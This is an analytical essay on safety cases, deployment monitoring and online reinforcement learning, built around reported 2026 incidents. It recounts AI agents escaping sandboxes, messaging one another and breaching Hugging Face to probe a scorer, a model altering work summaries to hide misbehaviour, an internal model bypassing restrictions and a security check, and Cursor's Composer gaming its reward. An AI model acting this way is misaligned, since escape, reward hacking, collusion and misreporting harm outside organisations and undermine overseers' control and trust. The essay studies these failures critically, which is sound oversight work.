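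Developers publish parts of a safety case in system cards, which they sometimes update, and in accounts of particular failures, such as OpenAI's on sycophancy and Anthropic's on Claude Code. System cards mostly record results, and readers can seldom tell from them which later observations would make the developer withdraw a conclusion. In October 2025, Anthropic went further with a pilot report on the risk that its deployed models might sabotage people's work, which set out an argument for outsiders to criticise.

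The EU's code of practice requires something closer to a dynamic safety case. A company that signs it must describe conditions under which its justification for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold, and update its report to regulators if the justification is seriously weakened. The company must generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. Companies don't have to publish the full reports, so outsiders will have difficulty judging whether the chosen conditions could realistically occur.

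Monitoring itself has no settled method. The US standards agency NIST held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers on it. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sort the work into six categories: whether the system still functions as intended, whether the service runs reliably, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on people. They found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary, but described its methods and vocabulary as immature. The difficulties include detecting drift, identifying deceptive behaviour, keeping logs across many computers and getting companies to share information about incidents. How often to monitor is also unresolved.

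Monitoring real use avoids the problem of models that recognise tests, because it directly measures the behaviour the developer wants to know about. However, the developer can't monitor copies of a published model that other people run on their own machines.

A popular chatbot handles 390 conversations in moments, but its developer cares about failures much rarer than 2%. To have the same 80% chance of detecting a rise from one harmful answer in 100,000 to two, with the same 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer would need to judge about 800,000 conversations. At a minute each, that is more than six years of full-time work for one person.

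An automated judge can check every answer, but its false flags may far outnumber the true ones. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. A billion answers would then produce about 1 million false flags and, at the lower failure rate, at most 10,000 true ones. If true failures doubled, total flags would rise by about 1%. They would rise by the same amount if the judge became 1% more likely to flag harmless answers, perhaps because users had started asking about different things. The developer has to keep checking the judge's decisions against human labels to tell which has happened.

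Monitoring also needs an indicator that measures harm. OpenAI's A/B tests in April 2025 measured users' approval, so more data would have made that measurement more precise without revealing the model's sycophancy.

### Learning from the public

A monitor can record a failure only after it happens, so a company that learns from operation is partly using the public as test subjects. Unlike the passengers who ordered Waymo's cars, the children who crossed in front of the cars had not agreed to take part. A company might also test less before release because it expects to find the remaining faults later.

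The usual response is staged release, in which the company gives a new version to a small share of users, watches the indicators, and expands the release only if those indicators stay within their limits. Bloomfield and Rushby's gradual deployment works this way. An early fault puts fewer people at risk, and the company can return to the old version quickly.

A small stage also produces little evidence. Suppose 5% of a fleet runs new software for three and a half weeks, and the whole fleet meets 3,000 school buses a week. The cars with the new software would meet about 525 buses. If they wrongly passed one in 2,000, the company would have a 77% chance of seeing no violation before full release. The company can extend the stage or concentrate the trial cars where there are many school buses, but then more children encounter the untested version.

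Developers can gather some evidence without putting the public at risk. A car can run the new software in the background while the old version drives, and record where the two would have acted differently. A chatbot's developer can make the same comparison on past requests, if users have agreed to that use of their data. In the school-bus case, such a trial might have shown that the new predictions would make stopped cars move forward. It couldn't have shown how the bus, the children and other drivers would have responded, because the car would not have made that move during the trial.

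Waiting to release a new system until testers have found every fault would also do harm if that system is safer than what it replaces. For a robotaxi with a good record, assured braking and a company that can update every car within two weeks, staged release is a reasonable way to find faults that testing missed. The argument is much weaker when a single failure could kill thousands of people or when the developer can't withdraw the system, as with published weights. Cârlan and colleagues accept this limit and say that getting the initial safety argument right still matters most for the most severe risks.

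## When training and testing act on the real world

In a staged release, the developer still finishes training a version before users get it. Some developers now train a model on its interactions with live users, so part of the training happens at run time. A model can also affect outsiders at design time. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into other organisations' computers.

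### Learning from live users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains two of its models this way. One is Tab, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Cursor trains Tab by online reinforcement learning, with rewards based on users' reactions to the live model (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

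0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to make no suggestion when p is lower. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The method requires each training step to use reactions to the version it adjusts, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next step. In September 2025 this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, so each version answered roughly 25 to 33 million of them. Jain mentions no test between one version and the next.

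Cursor tests its programming agent, Composer, between versions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor turns billions of tokens of user sessions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and runs the new version on its evaluation suites. If the suites show no significant regression, users get the new version. In an A/B test, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

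Cursor trains its Composer model on sessions with real users because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. This removes one of the gaps between testing and use, but it also lets the model exploit any flaw in the reward. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less, and changed the reward.

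Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users notice when the work isn't done. Their argument is convincing for failures that show up within minutes. But a programmer who accepts code with a hidden security flaw gives the same reward as one who accepts sound code, and the flaw may go unnoticed for months. The thumbs-up reward in OpenAI's sycophantic update had a similar weakness.

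### What a release means at this pace

A new version every five hours is about 34 a week. Strictly speaking, each is a learned system with its own baseline, but none stays in service long enough to build a record. To show with 95% confidence that a version fails in fewer than one session in 1,000, Cursor would need 3,000 sessions without a failure, and someone would have to judge ten sessions a minute to finish before the next version arrived.

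Small losses can also add up, as with the medical device updates. If each version does 0.05 percentage points worse than the last on some behaviour, a suite of 1,000 tasks can't detect the change, but after 30 days and 144 versions the loss is about seven points. To catch this, Cursor would also have to compare candidates with a fixed older version. A check that wrongly rejects 5% of good versions would block a good one about every four days.

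Cursor still announces named versions, and in 2026 it published benchmark results for one of them, Composer 2.5. For the versions in between, it makes more sense to assure the training loop than each set of weights. The baseline would then include the reward, the rules for collecting data, the tests and the means of restoring an older version. Cursor's change to the penalty for broken tool calls affected every later version, so it deserved more scrutiny than any single update.

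The developer would have to argue in the safety case that any version from this loop that passes the tests is acceptable. That argument may be good enough for a code editor, where a programmer can reject a bad suggestion, but it would be a poor one for a system that can do serious harm in two hours. At Tab's volume, a version that failed on one request per million would fail about 30 times before the next version replaced it.

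### From OpenAI's training runs to Hugging Face

Unlike Cursor, OpenAI did not intend its training to reach the public when it trained several research models by reinforcement learning in May and June 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of the training tasks gave the agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. Agents got around both restrictions when one left a message for others on 12 May and another reached the internet on 26 May.

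A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know the agents were communicating on this scale. They had the affected service repaired, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

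The evaluations measured how well the models could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and contact with one another. Over the following days they ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data and credentials. They also gained access to an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI company, and later took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

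Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to the discovery. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to investigate. According to Fortune (2026), their 91-page analysis covers only 7 to 13 July, so it leaves out the training runs in which the behaviour arose and the six days before OpenAI noticed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It finds that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

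OpenAI's account fits that finding. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most agents had already obtained an answer by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents' attack on another company did not raise their scores.

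Some of the evidence existed before the evaluation began. When OpenAI re-examined a training run that had contributed to the model, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on, and that training had reinforced the cheating. OpenAI also believes that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but this evidence is weakened because OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitoring. The monitors it had in July were not running on these evaluations.

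OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's harness and system prompt could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during this evaluation more than 100-fold. Suppose a model attempts this in one task in 100,000 in the product configuration and, assuming a 100-fold difference, one in 1,000 in the test configuration. A single pass through 898 tasks in the test configuration would then have a 59% chance of at least one such attempt (1 − 0.999⁸⁹⁸). A capability test needs few restrictions, a strong harness and many tries at the tasks, which also make it more dangerous to run.

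OpenAI isolated the model's weights and hardened its research systems. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it made monitoring of written reasoning compulsory in training and evaluations that use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

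### Other incidents in training and testing

Anthropic had misconfigured some of its evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April, and that a malicious package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Checking each test's configuration before the test starts is ordinary engineering and requires no theory of how the model thinks.

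OpenAI's new monitoring was tested by a real incident on 20 September, when a research model in training got past network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security…* reports that an alert went out within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, five times the 30 minutes allowed for the most severe alerts, until engineers ended it by hand. In response, OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

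In May and June, an effective response had come weeks after the first signs, so an alert within 15 minutes was a large improvement. The part that failed was an automatic switch. Its written requirement is simple, and engineers can test it by pulling the switch.

Other incidents affected outsiders. OpenAI found 53 cases in which user-supplied images ended up on image-hosting sites. The users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, but that doesn't mean they consented to publication. OpenAI's agents also entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and accessed non-public files, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency.

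ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries of its work to cover up mistakes or misbehaviour. A safety case based on those summaries would have relied on evidence the model had edited. OpenAI warned that its six examples do not show how often such incidents happen. It also introduced a procedure that lets any employee flag a case for investigation and ask for its publication.

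### Use inside the company

A model can also affect outsiders after training but before release, while the developer's own staff use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. In a limited internal trial, staff told it to post the results of a public programming benchmark only on the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. Unlike earlier models, which had given up, this one spent an hour finding a way round its restrictions and posted the results there.

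OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. This did no obvious harm, but it shows that ending a session doesn't undo its effects, and that publication is particularly hard to reverse.

In another case, the model bypassed a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. A gate that judges actions one at a time is poorly suited to catching this. OpenAI paused internal access, built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it. It also made the sessions easier for users to inspect.

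Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. The replays were few and did not always reproduce the original behaviour. They also came from the failures that had shaped the safeguards, so they were a poor test of how the safeguards would handle new failures.

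OpenAI's severity ratings also deserve some doubt. One action rated "low-severity" was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on a shared machine. It did no damage because it timed out. A safety engineer would normally rate such an event by the damage it could have done.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, a few weeks after restoring access and on the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. By then, staff sessions with the long-running model had a monitor, but the cybersecurity evaluations ran without one. A developer therefore needs to list every place where a model runs, because protecting one doesn't protect the others.

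### Which laws apply before release

Most duties under the EU's AI Act depend on a product reaching the market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before then, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Commission treats a general-purpose model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, but the duties may never apply to a research model that its developer never intends to release, such as the main model in the July incident.

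California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 according to TensorFeed, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. The break-in at Hugging Face was far smaller than the events the law defines as "catastrophic", such as those causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

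OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to meet both California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The framework applies its risk process to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, for the risk that they circumvent oversight. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover any of the 2026 incidents. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. None of the three laws requires a developer to show a regulator that a training run is safe before starting it.

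US federal guidance addresses training directly, but it is voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that three federal agencies issued ten practices in October 2026 for incidents in which agents undermine their operators' controls without being told to. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that a developer following the practices should start or resume a run only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. The developer should also plan to shut agents down when a monitor fails, and confirm that the shutdown mechanism works before restarting them.

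Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), models with "High" capability need adequate safeguards before deployment, and only those that reach "Critical" also need them during development. The July incident shows the weakness of that threshold, because the main model was probably below it. OpenAI describes that model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and raises possible Critical capability only for its later Astra models.

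### A safety case for a training run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the automatic stop failed, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it, as well as to deploy. But safety cases usually concern use, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still defines them in terms of deployment.

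The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups OpenAI's proposed safeguards into alignment training, containment and monitoring. They cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI presents them as good practice, but they can be arranged as an argument with three claims.

| Claim | Proposed evidence | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
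| The model rarely tries to break its limits | Reviewed training data, scoring that penalises cheating, a limit on how often the model recognises tests | Cheating became more common during a run that OpenAI later reviewed |
| If it tries, containment holds | Attacks on the sandbox by versions of the model still in training | Agents escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated |
| If containment fails, the run stops in time | Live monitoring, alerts to a person on call, an automatic pause, records nobody can alter | An alert came within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed |

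OpenAI also wants to keep the model's written reasoning hidden from the automated graders that score its work. If the graders could see the reasoning, training might reward reasoning that merely looks innocent, leaving the monitors little to detect.

The first two claims can be combined in a rough calculation:

expected escapes = tasks × share in which agents try × chance that an attempt succeeds

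Suppose the next stretch of training has 100,000 tasks and agents try to escape in one of every 1,000. If 300 deliberate attacks on the sandbox have all failed, then by the 3/n rule each attempt has at most a 1% chance of success. The developer should therefore expect at most one escape from the 100 attempts, which is still too many if the third claim is weak.

The calculation also treats the attempts as independent. In the July incident, agents told one another what had worked, so one success made the next more likely. Each figure describes the model before further training changes it. The altitude alert's evidence applied to a fixed baseline, but a training run has no fixed baseline, so the developer has to argue that the next stretch of training won't produce a model much better at escaping than the one it tested. Shorter stretches between reviews make that claim easier to support.

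### Training as a hazardous operation

Aviation has long treated some testing as dangerous. A prototype whose design is not yet approved needs permission to fly, and the permission limits who may be on board and where it may go. The test flight produces evidence, but it can also kill people on the ground. Training an agent that uses tools is similar once its actions can reach other people's computers.

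Models may also be least trustworthy during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that they may not yet have completed their safety training. A developer that assures only the released version therefore misses a period when the model may be very capable, lightly restrained and working on tasks that reward persistence.

The main practical objection to these precautions is the burden they impose. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* lists more computing, tighter controls and slower training cycles. A careful company also takes on this burden while its competitors may not. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories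 apply comparable standards. This is a good reason for common rules but a weak reason to skip the precautions, since part of the burden of the earlier approach fell on Hugging Face and the Australian government.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows how to make these arguments well. OpenAI concedes that they can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* goes further and argues that any list of hazards for frontier AI will be incomplete, possibly fatally, because people can't anticipate some outcomes. If so, a polished safety case could make a dangerous run look acceptable.

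That objection is strongest against the claim that the model won't try to escape. It is weaker against containment and much weaker against stopping a run, where engineers can define success and run drills. A written case that required a successful shutdown drill might well have exposed the faulty switch before 20 September. MIRI's argument is still a good reason to base the decision to continue mainly on the parts that engineers can test, and to stop when those parts are inadequate.

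A well-written case can also fail to influence the decision. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in October 2026. Robinson thought the problem lay in the companies' culture, deeper than particular rules or laws. The warnings of late May partly support him, because a team had the information and it did not reach the people who needed it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi judged that OpenAI's proposal would be far better than current practice if the company carried it out in full, but did not know whether it would be enough.

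### Developments since October 2026

On 23 October, OpenAI described how it was resuming frontier training with stronger defences. Its *Safety* news page lists a further system, Control Room, for tracking and stopping AI workloads, dated 9 November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published nine days later, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

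OpenAI also now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Cursor made the opposite choice, because simulated environments never quite match real ones. A model trained offline may first encounter the real internet when staff start using it, so the review before internal use is more important than it was when models had internet access during training.

OpenAI still reviews these decisions itself. Its Safety Advisory Group may review them, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the international standards OpenAI proposed in September would not automatically lead to licensing or mandatory review before release.

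According to InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders went further around the start of December and proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before a model passes each limit, its company would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate. For the first limit, it would have to prove that people can monitor the model well enough. The limits would rest largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's own figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.
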